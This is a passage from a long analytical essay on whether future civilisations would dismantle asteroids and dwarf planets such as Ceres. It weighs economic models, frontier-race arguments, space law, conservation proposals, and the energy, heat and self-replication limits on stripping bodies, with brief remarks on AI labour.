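Owners sell more slowly when the interest rate is lower. If extraction is free and buyers spend the same total every year whatever the price, the fraction of the remaining stock that owners sell each year equals the interest rate. Selling half the stock then takes 23 years at an interest rate of 3% and about 690 years at 0.1%.

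For asteroids, patience therefore has two opposing effects. It makes investors more willing to pay for the first mines, which need huge amounts of capital, and it makes the owners of a working mine less eager to empty it. The first effect should be much larger at present, since there are no mines. In a mature space industry the second could delay exhaustion by a long time, but in Hotelling's basic model the owners still eventually sell almost everything. They leave material behind only if extraction becomes too expensive or buyers find something cheaper.

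The rule also assumes that the owner will keep the mine. An owner who expects a rival or a government to seize it will dig as fast as he can, however patient he is. Real mineral prices have not followed the rule closely, partly because discoveries and better methods keep lowering costs, and that is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact figures.

### Waiting for a colder universe

A far longer delay appears in Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. They were looking for an answer to the Fermi question, which asks why humans see no sign of other civilisations if the universe is old enough to have produced many. Their answer, the aestivation hypothesis, is that advanced civilisations are dormant. (To aestivate is to sleep through a hot season.)

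A civilisation that plans far enough ahead could do more computing by saving its energy until the universe is colder. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T requires at least kT·ln(2) joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so the same amount of energy can erase more bits in colder surroundings. The radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and as the universe expands it will cool to a minimum of roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees in about 1.4 trillion years. Energy saved until then could power about 10³⁰ times as much irreversible computing. On this estimate, the mass-energy of Earth alone, used then, would support more computing than that of the whole observable universe used now.

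If this is right, a very patient civilisation might spread out, secure its territory and then leave almost all of it untouched. Its asteroids could stay in orbit for hundreds of billions of years, so a forecast that they will disappear within a million years would be wrong even for a patient, ambitious civilisation.

However, the hypothesis requires almost perfect patience. A gain of 10³⁰ spread over 1.4 trillion years is equivalent to growth of about one part in 20 billion a year. A civilisation that discounted the future faster than that would do better to start early. Sandberg and colleagues reply that a civilisation made of software could pause itself and experience the wait as an instant. But pausing would not remove the risk of losing the hoard, and if that risk was above one in 20 billion a year, starting early would still be better.

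Some of the losses would be natural. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a typical star radiates away less than a tenth of one per cent of its mass over its lifetime, that about 2.5% of the matter that goes into stars ends up in black holes, and that large galaxies probably lose less than 4% to escaping gas. These losses are trivial compared with a gain of 10³⁰. The expansion of the universe is more serious because it will put most galaxies out of reach, so a civilisation that wants their matter has to collect it early.

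Rivals are a greater danger to a sleeping civilisation than decay, because latecomers could use its material while it slept. Sandberg and colleagues accept this and suppose that the civilisation would leave machines on guard, which might stop younger civilisations from launching self-replicating probes. They suggest that defenders could have the advantage, because they can keep far more equipment at home than an attacker can carry across interstellar distances. But attackers could concentrate more and more resources on a single point over time, and Sandberg and colleagues don't settle which effect would win. The sleepers must also restrain their own members, any of whom could gain by starting early, much as rival colonists could in Hanson's frontier models.

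Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the physical argument for waiting. A computer has to get rid of the disorder that erasing bits creates, and the original argument assumed that this disorder must go into the background radiation. Today it can go elsewhere, because so much matter is out of equilibrium with its surroundings. A hot object next to a cold one can drive an engine that clears the computer's memory, and the number of bits it can clear depends on how far the two are from equilibrium, not on the temperature of deep space. A civilisation can therefore compute now without giving up any later computation, provided that it can run its machines reversibly, with almost no waste.

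Bennett and colleagues agree that waiting would make sense eventually, but only once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has exhausted every such imbalance within it. Until then, a cooling universe is an extra reason to take matter, including cold, inert matter that would otherwise be useless. Once its own stores of matter had settled at a single temperature, the civilisation could build large insulated containers, trap some of the colder background radiation inside, and run an engine on the temperature difference between the stores and the trapped radiation. It could repeat this as long as it could reach more matter. Cold asteroid rock could supply little energy, but it could form the container walls. Bennett and colleagues caution that their model leaves out many of the effects of an expanding universe, and that a more realistic one might remove the reason to wait altogether.

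## Could a civilisation agree to leave these bodies alone?

Proponents of the forecast think restraint will fail because an owner can keep an asteroid intact only while nobody else takes it. Even if nearly every community decides to leave the belt alone, one that disagrees can start mining it, and if that community keeps growing, it will eventually take everything the others spared.

Suppose a thousand independent groups can mine the belt, and each has a 99.9% chance of leaving it alone for a century. The chance that all of them leave it alone is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Over ten centuries it falls to about 0.005%.

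This arithmetic assumes that the others would let a single defector continue for decades. A group that began by mining one tonne a year and increased its output by 10% annually would need about 400 years to use up the belt, and even one that doubled its output every year would need about 60.

### Hanson's race to the frontier

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, described a setting in which nobody could stop it. He modelled a wave of colonists spreading between the stars. They land at an "oasis", such as a star with its planets and asteroids, build up industry there, and launch "seeds" towards new oases. Hanson assumes that colonists differ in their values, that colonies act independently, and that nothing travels faster than light. He also assumes that nobody enforces property rights in an empty oasis, so the first to arrive gets it. Near the front of the wave, where most oases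 are still empty, the average number of new colonies that each colony founds is

**G = R/(C × A)**

where R is the resources it has built up for launching, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the trip.

If a colony can launch a million seeds and one in 10,000 survives, G is 100. A rival could launch sooner with fewer seeds, or aim farther and lose more of them, and still replace itself while pulling ahead. Its descendants would then have first choice of the oases in front. Other colonists could overtake them in the same way, until those at the front had given up all their spare growth for speed. G would then be 1, meaning that on average only one seed from each oasis founds a new colony, however many set out.

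Colonists in this position would use enormous amounts of resources to go faster. Suppose the risk per light-year is constant and only one seed in a trillion survives the journey. A seed tough enough to halve the risk per light-year would then be worth a million ordinary ones. Anyone who saved resources for later, or spared an asteroid for its beauty, would fall behind, so the colonists at the front would all be those who used their resources, even if most of the original settlers had preferred to save them.

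Hanson, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, applied the model to our descendants a million years from now. He added that defending an occupied oasis would take fewer resources than conquering it. He thinks one or two colonists determined to win could be enough to start the race, given enough generations of competition. He gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants.

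Even if the model is right, the fastest colonists would not necessarily strip everything. They would start with the best material, such as asteroids with a useful composition and plenty of starlight, and would send out seeds once their growth began to slow. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. They would probably leave a cold dwarf planet mostly untouched too, because its material takes a long time to lift out.

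People who stayed behind might use up what the colonists left. Hanson expects that a few of them could eventually fill the abandoned region with developed colonies. But he says the colonisation race would have little influence on what these people wanted, so their choices could be fairly arbitrary. The frontier argument is therefore better evidence that someone will use up the convenient asteroids than that anyone will dismantle a dwarf planet like Pluto.

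### Policing a single solar system

Hanson's colonists escape control because a fast seed on its way to another star is hard to influence from home. Light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star, but only 13 to 33 minutes to travel between Earth and Ceres and four to seven hours to reach Pluto. A mine on Ceres also stays in a predictable orbit, where other people can inspect it, seize its cargo or destroy its equipment.

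Hanson thinks central control could work for a while. As long as the economy near Earth was growing or innovating quickly, later, richer expeditions could overrun anyone who had left without permission. Punishment would become impractical only after growth at home slowed. He also allows that a strong government could keep colonisation slow if it lasted a million years and colonists everywhere helped enforce its wishes.

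*Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) describes the philosopher Émile Torres's more pessimistic view of interstellar settlement. Torres argues that nobody could create an interstellar authority strong enough to keep order, so settled space would fall into a war of all against all. The argument may hold over many light-years, but it is much weaker for a region that a radio signal can cross in hours.

Policing the Solar System would still be difficult. It contains millions of asteroids, and a state powerful enough to enforce a ban would also be well placed to break it. But enforcers could ignore small violations. Someone who secretly removed a ten-thousandth of the main belt would have to move as much material as Earth's iron-ore mines would produce in 96,000 years at today's rate, and 99.99% of the belt would remain.

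Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes policing other star systems by putting a superintelligent guardian on each probe, powerful enough to dominate the colony that the probe founds. The guardian would let no further probe leave without a copy of itself. It would also enforce rules against racing, so that colonists would not burn resources to arrive first. This would remove the problem of catching up with offenders, but somebody would have to control every launch from the beginning, because a single group that left without a guardian could restart Hanson's race.

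### Would selection be strong enough?

Natural selection needs variation and many generations, and machines that spread between the stars might have little variation and few generations. Digital systems can compare several copies of their instructions and correct errors, so a probe's distant descendants could have exactly the same goals as the original. Sandberg (2018) adds in *Space races* that probes sent straight to distant galaxies would pass through few generations. Hanson's colonists make many short hops, which gives selection far more opportunity.

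Unselfish goals might also slow a probe very little. It needs a great deal of scientific and navigational data anyway, so instructions about what to do after the race might increase its memory by only a billionth. If they slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years, a far smaller gap than random delays along the way would cause. The expansion of the universe also limits how far anyone can travel, so the race would end before such a small handicap could matter.

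These points give more reason to expect the colonists' values to survive than to expect the asteroids to survive. Considerate colonists would have to consume material as fast as ruthless ones to keep up, and could preserve what was left only after the frontier had moved on. Colonists who refused to touch asteroids from the start would fall behind because they would have less fuel and fewer factories.

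Competition could also encourage mining even without natural selection. Sandberg considers two groups that race for the same territory and can see each other's plans. The group with more resources wins everywhere, because it can match every probe its rival sends and use the surplus to make its own probes faster. If both groups expect such a race, each has a reason to gather as much material as it can near home before launching.

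### What space law allows

The main legal limit today is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) reports that the treaty had 110 parties and that most legal scholars regard it as a source of customary law. Article II forbids nations to appropriate the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. The treaty also requires governments to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. It does not state who owns material that a company has dug up.

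Several countries have passed laws recognising ownership of resources extracted in space. A United States statute of 2015 entitles American citizens to own and sell asteroid material they obtain commercially, subject to the country's international obligations, but disclaims American sovereignty over the bodies themselves. Luxembourg followed in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. Under the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that dozens of countries have signed since 2020, extracting resources does not inherently count as national appropriation.

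The distinction between a body and the material taken from it makes sense for a small mine but is much harder to maintain for stripping, because a company that removed a whole asteroid would own everything the asteroid had been made of. No court has had to decide whether that would count as appropriation.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 is stricter. It declares the natural resources of the Moon and the Solar System's other bodies the common heritage of mankind, and commits its parties to set up an international system to manage them when extraction is about to become feasible. But only a handful of states have ratified it, none with its own space programme, and most scholars consider it a failure, according to *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*.

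The resulting system resembles fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns the fish until someone catches them. It is also close to Hanson's assumption that an oasis belongs to whoever gets there first. A conservation group cannot buy Ceres to protect it, and a miner who leaves ore in place cannot claim ownership of it when a rival arrives. No widely accepted treaty limits the total amount of material people may take.

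### Reserving seven-eighths

Elvis and Milligan propose a "one-eighth principle", under which humanity, across all generations, would use at most an eighth of the Solar System's exploitable material for as long as economic growth remained exponential. That material includes planets and their atmospheres, moons, rings, comets and asteroids. It excludes the Sun, and would exclude Jupiter too if its gravity made extraction impractical. The other seven-eighths would become wilderness, which scientists and other visitors could enter but nobody could use as a resource.

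They would measure the use of asteroids by mass, and of planets and large moons by surface area. For Ceres and the other very large asteroids, surface area might be the better measure. Each region would start with a limit of one-eighth, but restraint in one region could offset heavier use in a comparable one. Regulators could also count each tonne from Ceres as two, to encourage miners to go elsewhere.

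These details decide which bodies survive. Ceres has three times the mass of the main belt's allowance, so nobody could dismantle it without a trade. Pluto has only about 11% of the Kuiper belt's mass and would just fit within its allowance. Trading could do far more damage. The main belt makes up only 2% of the two belts' combined mass, so if negotiators treated the belts as comparable, miners could strip the entire main belt and stay well below the overall limit. Elvis and Milligan suggest scale, rarity and accessibility as tests of comparability, any of which might prevent this, but they leave the decision to negotiation.

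They want the rule adopted now because nobody yet depends on the material it would protect. By the time use reached an eighth, which they estimate would take about 400 years, powerful industries would have an interest in using more. They reject stricter limits, such as a sixteenth, because small errors in the growth rate would make the warning much less reliable. The rule could lapse if the economy stopped growing exponentially, or if people developed a reliable way to stop that growth in time.

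Elvis and Milligan also want the Solar System surveyed before anyone chooses which eighth to use. At about 15 planetary missions a decade, the rate they give, visiting each of its nearly 200 round worlds once would take 130 years.

The proposal is weakest on enforcement. Elvis and Milligan prefer bargaining among interested parties to a central authority, which they doubt could control the whole Solar System in the long run. They mention the Belovezhskaya pushcha, an ancient European forest that was protected from competing interests under Soviet control and is now partly at risk. The example also weakens the case for their own rule, which would have to survive about four centuries of political change before it prevented anyone from mining.

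### Slowing down without a treaty

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggest that exponential growth may be unsustainable, so that fast-growing civilisations either slow down or collapse. This could explain why none has visibly filled the galaxy. Haqq-Misra and Baum also point out that some human populations, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari, have never expanded exponentially. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) connects their idea with ecological economics and with evidence of how fast the human economy has grown since the 1950s.

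Growth in the use of a finite stock must end, but it might end too late to save the asteroids. Haqq-Misra and Baum accept that a civilisation might be able to grow exponentially until it has colonised its whole solar system. In that case, it could empty the asteroid belt before the limit stopped its growth, and growing more slowly would only delay this.

Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, suggests that a civilisation might stop because extra material eventually brings little benefit. If well-being rises with the logarithm of resources, as some studies of income suggest, every doubling adds the same amount. Going from an eighth of the belt to all of it would then add only as much as going from one tonne to eight. This is plausible for people's comfort but less convincing for a competition, where having slightly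 more than a rival may decide who wins.

Some philosophers propose a deliberate pause. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) cites a description by the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, of a "long reflection" that might last tens of thousands of years. During this time, humanity would work out what is ultimately valuable before taking irreversible steps such as spreading to the stars. The philosopher William MacAskill, quoted in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, also imagines tens of thousands of years without any real move towards the stars. These proposals concern other stars, but a pause meant to keep the asteroid belt available would have to restrict mining there too. Otherwise even slow growth could use up the belt long before the reflection ended.

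Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects that ordinary choices add up within decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. People would get used to a static society, and if a small group could veto any proposal to end the pause, it might never end. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, sees a problem before the reflection even begins. Humanity is supposed to make itself safe first, but eliminating the risk of nuclear war might require a global government or a single dominant power. Creating one would be the kind of momentous decision the reflection was meant to consider.

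Hanson's objection to a pause in nearly everything is strong, but it is much weaker against a ban on stripping asteroids. Governments could watch for huge mining operations without controlling how people live, and Hanson agrees that slowing change in a few areas for a limited time might be possible. But a temporary ban would only postpone stripping, and a delay of 10,000 years is 1% of a million-year forecast.

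Ambitious colonists might even accept a delay. By Sandberg's reasoning, a probe travelling a billion light-years at close to the speed of light gains by waiting 10,000 years if better technology then makes it one part in 100,000 faster. But a group that expected to lose an open race would have a reason to launch early and in secret.

### One civilisation or many

The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman thought that only civilisations without aggressive tendencies would survive long enough to settle much of the galaxy. In a passage that Hanson quotes, they add that this restraint must apply "with very high precision" to every state and every individual. Critics of such explanations find that much agreement implausible. The objection is strongest for many civilisations, because societies that have never met cannot negotiate or punish each other. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes,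 and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) raises it against Haqq-Misra and Baum. It argues that if limits to growth stop only some civilisations from settling other stars, the absence of the rest still needs explaining.

Civilisations could all leave their asteroids alone without an agreement if they had the same reason to. Suppose there is a 10% chance that diminishing returns, or something equally general, stops every advanced civilisation from stripping its asteroids. The chance that they all leave them alone is then at least 10%, however many civilisations there are. But the cause would have to work without exception, even in societies very unlike ours.

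If civilisations are common, there is good reason to expect stripping somewhere, because preventing it everywhere would require all of them to agree. This gives little reason to expect it in the Solar System, where people can make and enforce rules whatever civilisations around other stars do, unless those civilisations come here.

That difference would shrink if humans settled other stars. A thousand human colonies separated by years of travel would have nearly as much trouble policing one another as a thousand alien civilisations, although they could begin with the same rules. Some might strip their own asteroids while people here continued to protect Ceres.

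## Could machines take a dwarf planet apart?

An agreement to protect Ceres matters only if somebody could otherwise dismantle it. Nobody can today. Exploratory engineering uses known physics to work out whether a technology that nobody can yet build is possible, and for dismantling a dwarf planet, that calculation starts with gravity.

### The energy needed

Imagine peeling a uniform sphere one thin layer at a time and carrying each layer so far away that it never falls back. When the remaining ball has radius r and density ρ, its mass is (4/3)πρr³, and a layer of thickness dr has mass 4πρr²dr. The energy needed to remove the layer is the product of those two masses and the gravitational constant G, divided by r. This comes to (16/3)π²Gρ²r⁴dr. Adding up all the layers out to the full radius R gives (16/15)π²Gρ²R⁵. In terms of the total mass M, that is

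**E = 3GM²/5R**

*Terraforming the dwarf planet* (Janhunen, 2020) gives Ceres's mass as 9.38 × 10²⁰ kg and its radius as 470 km, so E is about 7.5 × 10²⁵ joules. The table compares this with the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts and with present human energy use, which the physicist Damon Binder puts at 18 trillion watts in *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*.

| Body | Minimum energy (J) | Per kilogram | Time the Sun takes to emit it | Years of present human energy use |
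|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceres | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | 80 kJ | 0.2 seconds | 130,000 |
| Pluto | 5.7 × 10²⁷ | 440 kJ | 15 seconds | 10 million |
| Mercury | 1.8 × 10³⁰ | 5.5 MJ | 79 minutes | 3.2 billion |

Dispersing Ceres would take far more energy than today's power stations could supply, but a civilisation that captured most of the Sun's light would have more than enough.

The minimum energy applies only to a perfectly efficient process and a body of uniform density. A body with a dense core takes somewhat more energy to disperse. The minimum also excludes digging, refining, and moving the material to where it will be used, which for Ceres would take far more energy than lifting it. Binder reports that making most materials from their natural sources takes at least a few megajoules per kilogram, and often tens. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, refining all of Ceres would take 125 times as much energy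 as dispersing it. Sending the material towards Earth's orbit would take another 12 megajoules per kilogram, not counting any braking on arrival.

Janhunen reaches a similar conclusion in a design for a settlement in orbit around Ceres. A space elevator there would need a cable 1,024 km long and could lift material using 54 kilojoules per kilogram, which he considers small compared with the energy needed to turn it into habitats. This is below the minimum in the table because the elevator draws some of its energy from Ceres's rotation. The saving would run out before Ceres was fully dismantled, because the rotation holds only about 2% of the energy needed to disperse the whole body.

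### A loop that builds its own power supply

The best-known scheme for collecting energy on this scale is in Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They wanted to show that a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach using, at most, about six hours of the Sun's output. They proposed capturing that energy with a Dyson swarm made from Mercury. Miners would send material into orbit, factories would turn it into solar collectors, and the collectors would beam power back to the mines.

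Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. They assume that a third of the sunlight reaching the collectors becomes usable energy at the mine, and that a tenth of this energy is used to launch material, which takes 9 megajoules per kilogram. The rest is lost or used to break chemical bonds and process the material. They also assume that half the planet's material is suitable for collectors, that collectors weigh 3.92 kg per square metre, and that turning mined material into working collectors in the right orbit takes five years.

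At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square metre of collector receives about 9,000 watts. Of this, 3,000 watts reach the mine and 300 go into launching, enough to lift about 1,050 kg of material a year. Half of that material is usable, which is enough to make roughly 135 more square metres of collector every year. A collector supplies as much energy as it took to make in less than three days, but the new collectors do not start operating for five years.

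Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that this loop would take Mercury apart in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026), a study of removing mass from the Sun to prolong its life, relies on the same loop to produce a swarm within decades.

A short equation shows how much depends on the five-year delay. If A(t) is the collector area at time t, in years, and τ is the cycle time, then

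**dA/dt = 135·A(t − τ)**

because the collectors that start work today contain material launched τ years ago.

| Cycle time | Doubling time of the swarm | Time to lift all of Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12 days | 1.7 years |
| 1 year | 10 weeks | 10 years |
| 5 years | 8.5 months | 36 years |
| 20 years | 2.3 years | 112 years |
| 100 years | 9 years | 440 years |
| 500 years | 39 years | 1,700 years |

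This version is cruder than Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation. For example, it keeps the energy needed to lift each kilogram constant as the planet shrinks. It gives a total of 36 years, while they found 31. The other assumptions matter less than the delay. With a five-year cycle, cutting the energy efficiency tenfold raises the total from 36 years to 59, and starting with a tenth of the panels adds a little over two years. Armstrong and Sandberg also argue that as long as the loop works at all, exponential growth takes the planet apart in a few cycles.

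### Getting rid of the heat

*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* describes a serious flaw in the 31-year figure. Near the end of the project, a large share of the Sun's output would go to one small planet, and most of it would turn into heat. A planet in empty space can lose heat only by radiating it. If Mercury had to radiate the Sun's entire output, its surface would reach about 97,000 kelvin. The material with the highest known melting point melts at around 4,000 kelvin. Mercury's own rock and iron would melt at about 2,000 kelvin and boil at about 3,000, destroying the launch equipment.

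A surface at temperature T radiates at most σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. If every joule used for lifting releases another joule of heat at the surface, the shortest possible time to take the body apart is the energy needed to disperse it divided by the total power its surface can radiate.

| Surface temperature | Ceres (years) | Pluto (years) | Mercury (years) |
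|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 1,900 | 22,000 | impossible, as sunlight alone keeps it hotter |
| 1,000 K | 15 | 180 | 14,000 |
| 2,000 K | 1 | 11 | 850 |

Even at 4,000 kelvin, Mercury would take 53 years. All these times would be two-thirds longer if they allowed for the surface shrinking as the work goes on. Armstrong and Sandberg's own assumptions are less favourable, with only a tenth of the energy going into launching. If the rest all became heat on the planet, taking Mercury apart at 1,000 kelvin would take about 200,000 years.

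*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* also considers ways around the limit. Pumping the heat into the planet's interior would not work for long. At full solar power, all of Mercury would melt within hours even if the heat spread evenly, and in practice the heat would penetrate only about 25 metres into the rock in a decade. Throwing rock a few hundred metres up for passing spacecraft to catch looks more promising, because much of the heat would be released in the spacecraft instead of on the ground. Nobody has worked out how large the catchers would have to be to survive the collisions.

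Another objection is that mirrors and lenses cannot make a target brighter than the surface of the Sun. This limits the power that mirrors could deliver to Mercury to about 5 × 10²¹ watts, much less than the plan needs. A critic in an online discussion put the limit at about 10¹⁵ watts, a billionth of what the plan calls for. That figure is far too low because the critic took the Sun's radius to be half a million times Mercury's, when it is about 285 times.

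A co-author replied that the collectors would turn sunlight into electricity or microwaves and send that to Mercury, rather than heat the planet with mirrors. This answers the objection because the focusing limit applies to light and heat, not to electricity. A solar-powered arc welder can get hotter than the Sun's surface without breaking any law of physics. The collectors would have to release waste heat into space as they convert the sunlight.

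The author accepted that removing heat was difficult and could slow concentrated mining. He saw this as a reason to work in many places in the asteroid belt instead. He was more concerned about planning, particularly how many of each kind of machine to build at each stage.

The heat limit rules out taking Mercury apart in 31 years, at least by the method described, but even 200,000 years would fit within a million-year forecast.

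### Small, cold bodies

Heat is much less of a problem for small bodies. At a given density, the energy needed to disperse a body rises with the fifth power of its radius, while the area that radiates heat rises only with the square, so the minimum time set by heat grows with the cube of the radius. For an asteroid 10 km wide, the dispersal energy is about 8 joules per kilogram, roughly what it takes to lift a kilogram one metre on Earth. Miners could also spread the work over millions of asteroids.

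Ceres is an intermediate case. If its surface stayed at room temperature, so that something like today's machinery could run there, lifting all its material into space would take at least 1,900 years. Refining all of it on the surface would take over 200,000 years at 10 megajoules per kilogram, because refining releases far more heat than lifting. But lifting takes so little energy on Ceres that miners could send raw rock into orbit and refine it in factories with as many radiators as they liked.

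Machines farther from the Sun would have less solar energy to use, because sunlight weakens with the square of the distance. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) gives 1,374 watts per square metre near Earth and 50 near Jupiter. Ceres receives about 180, a fiftieth of what Mercury receives, and Pluto receives less than one.

The weak light at Ceres hardly matters for lifting material. Ceres gets a fiftieth of the light Mercury does, but raising a kilogram from its surface takes only about a seventieth of the energy. Refining, however, takes about as much energy anywhere. If Armstrong and Sandberg's loop ran at Ceres with the same processing energy per kilogram and five-year cycle, the number of collectors would double every 1.7 years, instead of every 8.5 months at Mercury. They would finish taking Ceres apart in about 80 years if heat were no obstacle. At Pluto, the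 doubling time would be about 50 years and the whole process would take about 2,600 years. Power beamed from nearer the Sun, or a working fusion reactor, could shorten these times.

Moving to the asteroid belt would work better with thinner collectors. The co-author who replied to the focusing objection now prefers a swarm of light foils, partly held up by the pressure of sunlight. He estimates that this would use only the largest asteroids and spare Mercury. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) supports this by calculating the mass of the lightest possible swarm. If a collector weighs less than about 0.8 grams per square metre, sunlight pushes it outwards more strongly than the Sun's gravity pulls it in. At Earth's distance from the Sun, a complete swarm with that weight per square metre would weigh about 2 × 10²⁰ kg, roughly a fifth of Ceres. A smaller swarm closer in would need less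 material.

Thinner collectors make it easier to capture the Sun's light, but they weaken the case for stripping dwarf planets, because a complete swarm of the thinnest ones would need only about 8% of the main belt's mass. *Ground to Dust* (2025) finds that collectors on random, unguided orbits would smash one another to pieces within about a year. Orderly orbits and steering could prevent this, but only for as long as somebody maintained them.

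### Machines that copy themselves

Every version of the loop assumes that the equipment can make more equipment. Nobody has built a complete system that can replicate itself from raw rock. According to Borgue and Hein, the closest existing hardware only assembles copies of itself from prefabricated parts.

One design for a small spacecraft, under 100 kg, uses current or near-term technology. The spacecraft could reproduce an estimated 70% of its own mass from asteroid material, mostly by 3D printing. It would have to bring its microchips and other small electronics from Earth, because machines that can print such parts are heavy, complicated and hard to copy.

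The missing 30% is a bigger obstacle than it looks. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) defines "closure" as the ability to reproduce every part of a system in space, with nothing more from Earth. Without full closure, imports grow as fast as the industry does. If collectors made from half of Ceres needed even a millionth of their mass from Earth, the shipments would total 470 billion tonnes, more than four times all the material that people extracted in 2024. Stripping a dwarf planet therefore requires near-perfect closure, or at least chip factories in space.

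Engineers could work up to self-replicating machines by starting with simple ones that cannot copy themselves and having each generation build a more capable one. The bootstrapping paper favours this approach because a complete replicator would be expensive to launch. One earlier design for a complete replicator had a mass of 100 tonnes, including 12 tonnes of paving robots and 4.4 tonnes of mining robots.

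Armstrong and Sandberg argue that replicators must be possible because nature is full of them. An acorn weighs about a gram, runs on sunlight and builds a large structure that produces more acorns. They add that a spaceship carrying human couples, life support and a factory would count as a self-replicating probe, though a slow and heavy one. This is a good argument that no law of physics forbids self-replication, but weaker evidence that anyone can build a replicator for an asteroid, since an acorn depends on soil, air and liquid water and makes no solar panels or rocket engines.

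Even a large, slow replicator might be adequate. Armstrong and Sandberg cite Robert Freitas's 1980 design for a 500-tonne fusion-powered probe that would take 500 years to copy itself, and they treat it as an upper limit on the size of a workable replicator. As the earlier table shows, dismantling Mercury with a 500-year cycle would take about 1,700 years if heat were no obstacle.

### How much would AI labour speed things up?

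Borgue and Hein named artificial intelligence as a main limit, because their probe would need people on Earth to handle some of its navigation, and a large replicating factory would need far more supervision. Binder (2026) has since observed, in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. The ability to write code doesn't prove that AI can run a mine, but limited machine intelligence is now a weaker reason to think replicators impossible.

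Many people who write about advanced AI expect Dyson swarms within a few years of automated research. In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Denain and Ho complain that hardly anyone checks how hard such things would be to build. They propose choosing one precisely defined technology, stating the number and abilities of the AI workers, and estimating how long they would take to build it. They consider *Eternity in six hours* a striking example of the engineering half of this work, but it makes no explicit assumptions about AI labour. The only public study they could think of that combines engineering analysis with such assumptions is Binder's work on energy.

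Binder asks how quickly a solar power system could produce the energy needed to build another one if robots did all the work. His panel is a plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over fields. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre and only has to last a year. With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, the system would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days, compared with 1.6 years for utility-scale solar power in his model of an electrified American economy. When he includes the factories and a delay of up to twelve days at each link in the supply chain, the shortest doubling time is between about ten days and a month.

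Binder designed the system for Earth, where his proposed sites receive an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre over day and night. A panel at Ceres that always faced the Sun would receive about 180 watts and would not need batteries for the night. Judging by energy alone, his doubling times might not be much longer in the asteroid belt. Ceres also has plenty of carbon and hydrogen, the main ingredients of plastic. But the film would have to survive radiation and vacuum, and the factories would have to work in very weak gravity on unfamiliar rock.

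Binder expects mining and smelting to keep up with growth, but thinks that robots, vehicles and silicon chips could limit it more than energy does because their supply chains are long. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* he uses data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. *The industrial explosion* gives a similar doubling time for robot factories and suggests that nanotechnology, which is far more speculative, could double in days or weeks.

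The first square kilometre of Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors would weigh about 4,000 tonnes. Growing from there to half the mass of Ceres takes about 47 doublings, or 47 years at one doubling a year, though the heat limit on Ceres would slow the last few. If growth were a hundred times slower, it would take 4,700 years. AI labour could therefore greatly affect whether stripping begins this century, but a forecast that it will happen within a million years would come true even if each doubling took 20,000 years.

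### Possibility, dates and motives

Epoch AI describes two successes of exploratory engineering. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years before the first one was launched. Epoch AI admits that it picked these cases to make its point and that a full record, including failures, might look much worse. Even these successes didn't establish when the technology would be built, since Tsiolkovsky's equation would be just as correct if no rocket had reached space until 2044.

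No known law of physics prevents a civilisation from dismantling Ceres. Enough energy is available, and living things show that self-replication is possible. Heat limits how fast the work can go, but a patient civilisation could accept the delay. The remaining doubt is whether people or machines can build a replicator that makes nearly all of its own parts, and calculation can't settle that without an attempt to build one.

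Physics also cannot show that anyone will want to do it. Armstrong and Sandberg thought that a major government could already set up a small mine on Mercury, but they expected the cost to put governments off. They argued separately that, among many groups, at least one would probably want to expand. A forum user who shared Moorhouse (2026), an interview with Binder, similarly thought Binder's work showed that explosive industrial growth was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was.

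Janhunen's settlement would need 10 million kilograms of material for each inhabitant, mostly soil and radiation shielding. The largest version he considers would house 800 billion people, about a hundred times the world's present population, yet use less than 1% of Ceres.

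## What do the costs of reaching asteroids today say about the distant future?

Whether anyone will want to dismantle a dwarf planet depends partly on the cost. So far, people have paid for three missions that together brought about 127 grams of asteroid material back to Earth.

### Grams returned and money spent

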